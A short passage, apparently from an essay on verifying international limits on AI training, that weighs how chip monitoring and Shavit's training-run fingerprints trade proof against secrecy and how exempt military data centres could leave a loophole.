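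Better monitoring equipment may not settle the matter because, Daley argues, it can also reveal more secrets. A satellite photograph of a data centre exposes few secrets but proves little. A device that records what every chip is doing could prove that no forbidden run took place, but it might also expose a company's methods or the intelligence work its government does on the same machines. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made a similar argument about weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020).

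Shavit's fingerprints reduce this problem, because nobody can work out a model's weights from a fingerprint. To check one, however, inspectors need the training code and some of the data, so the rerun would have to take place on computers that both sides trusted not to leak. Governments might accept this for commercial data centres but refuse to admit inspectors to military ones. If a treaty exempted these, a government could carry out the forbidden training run there.
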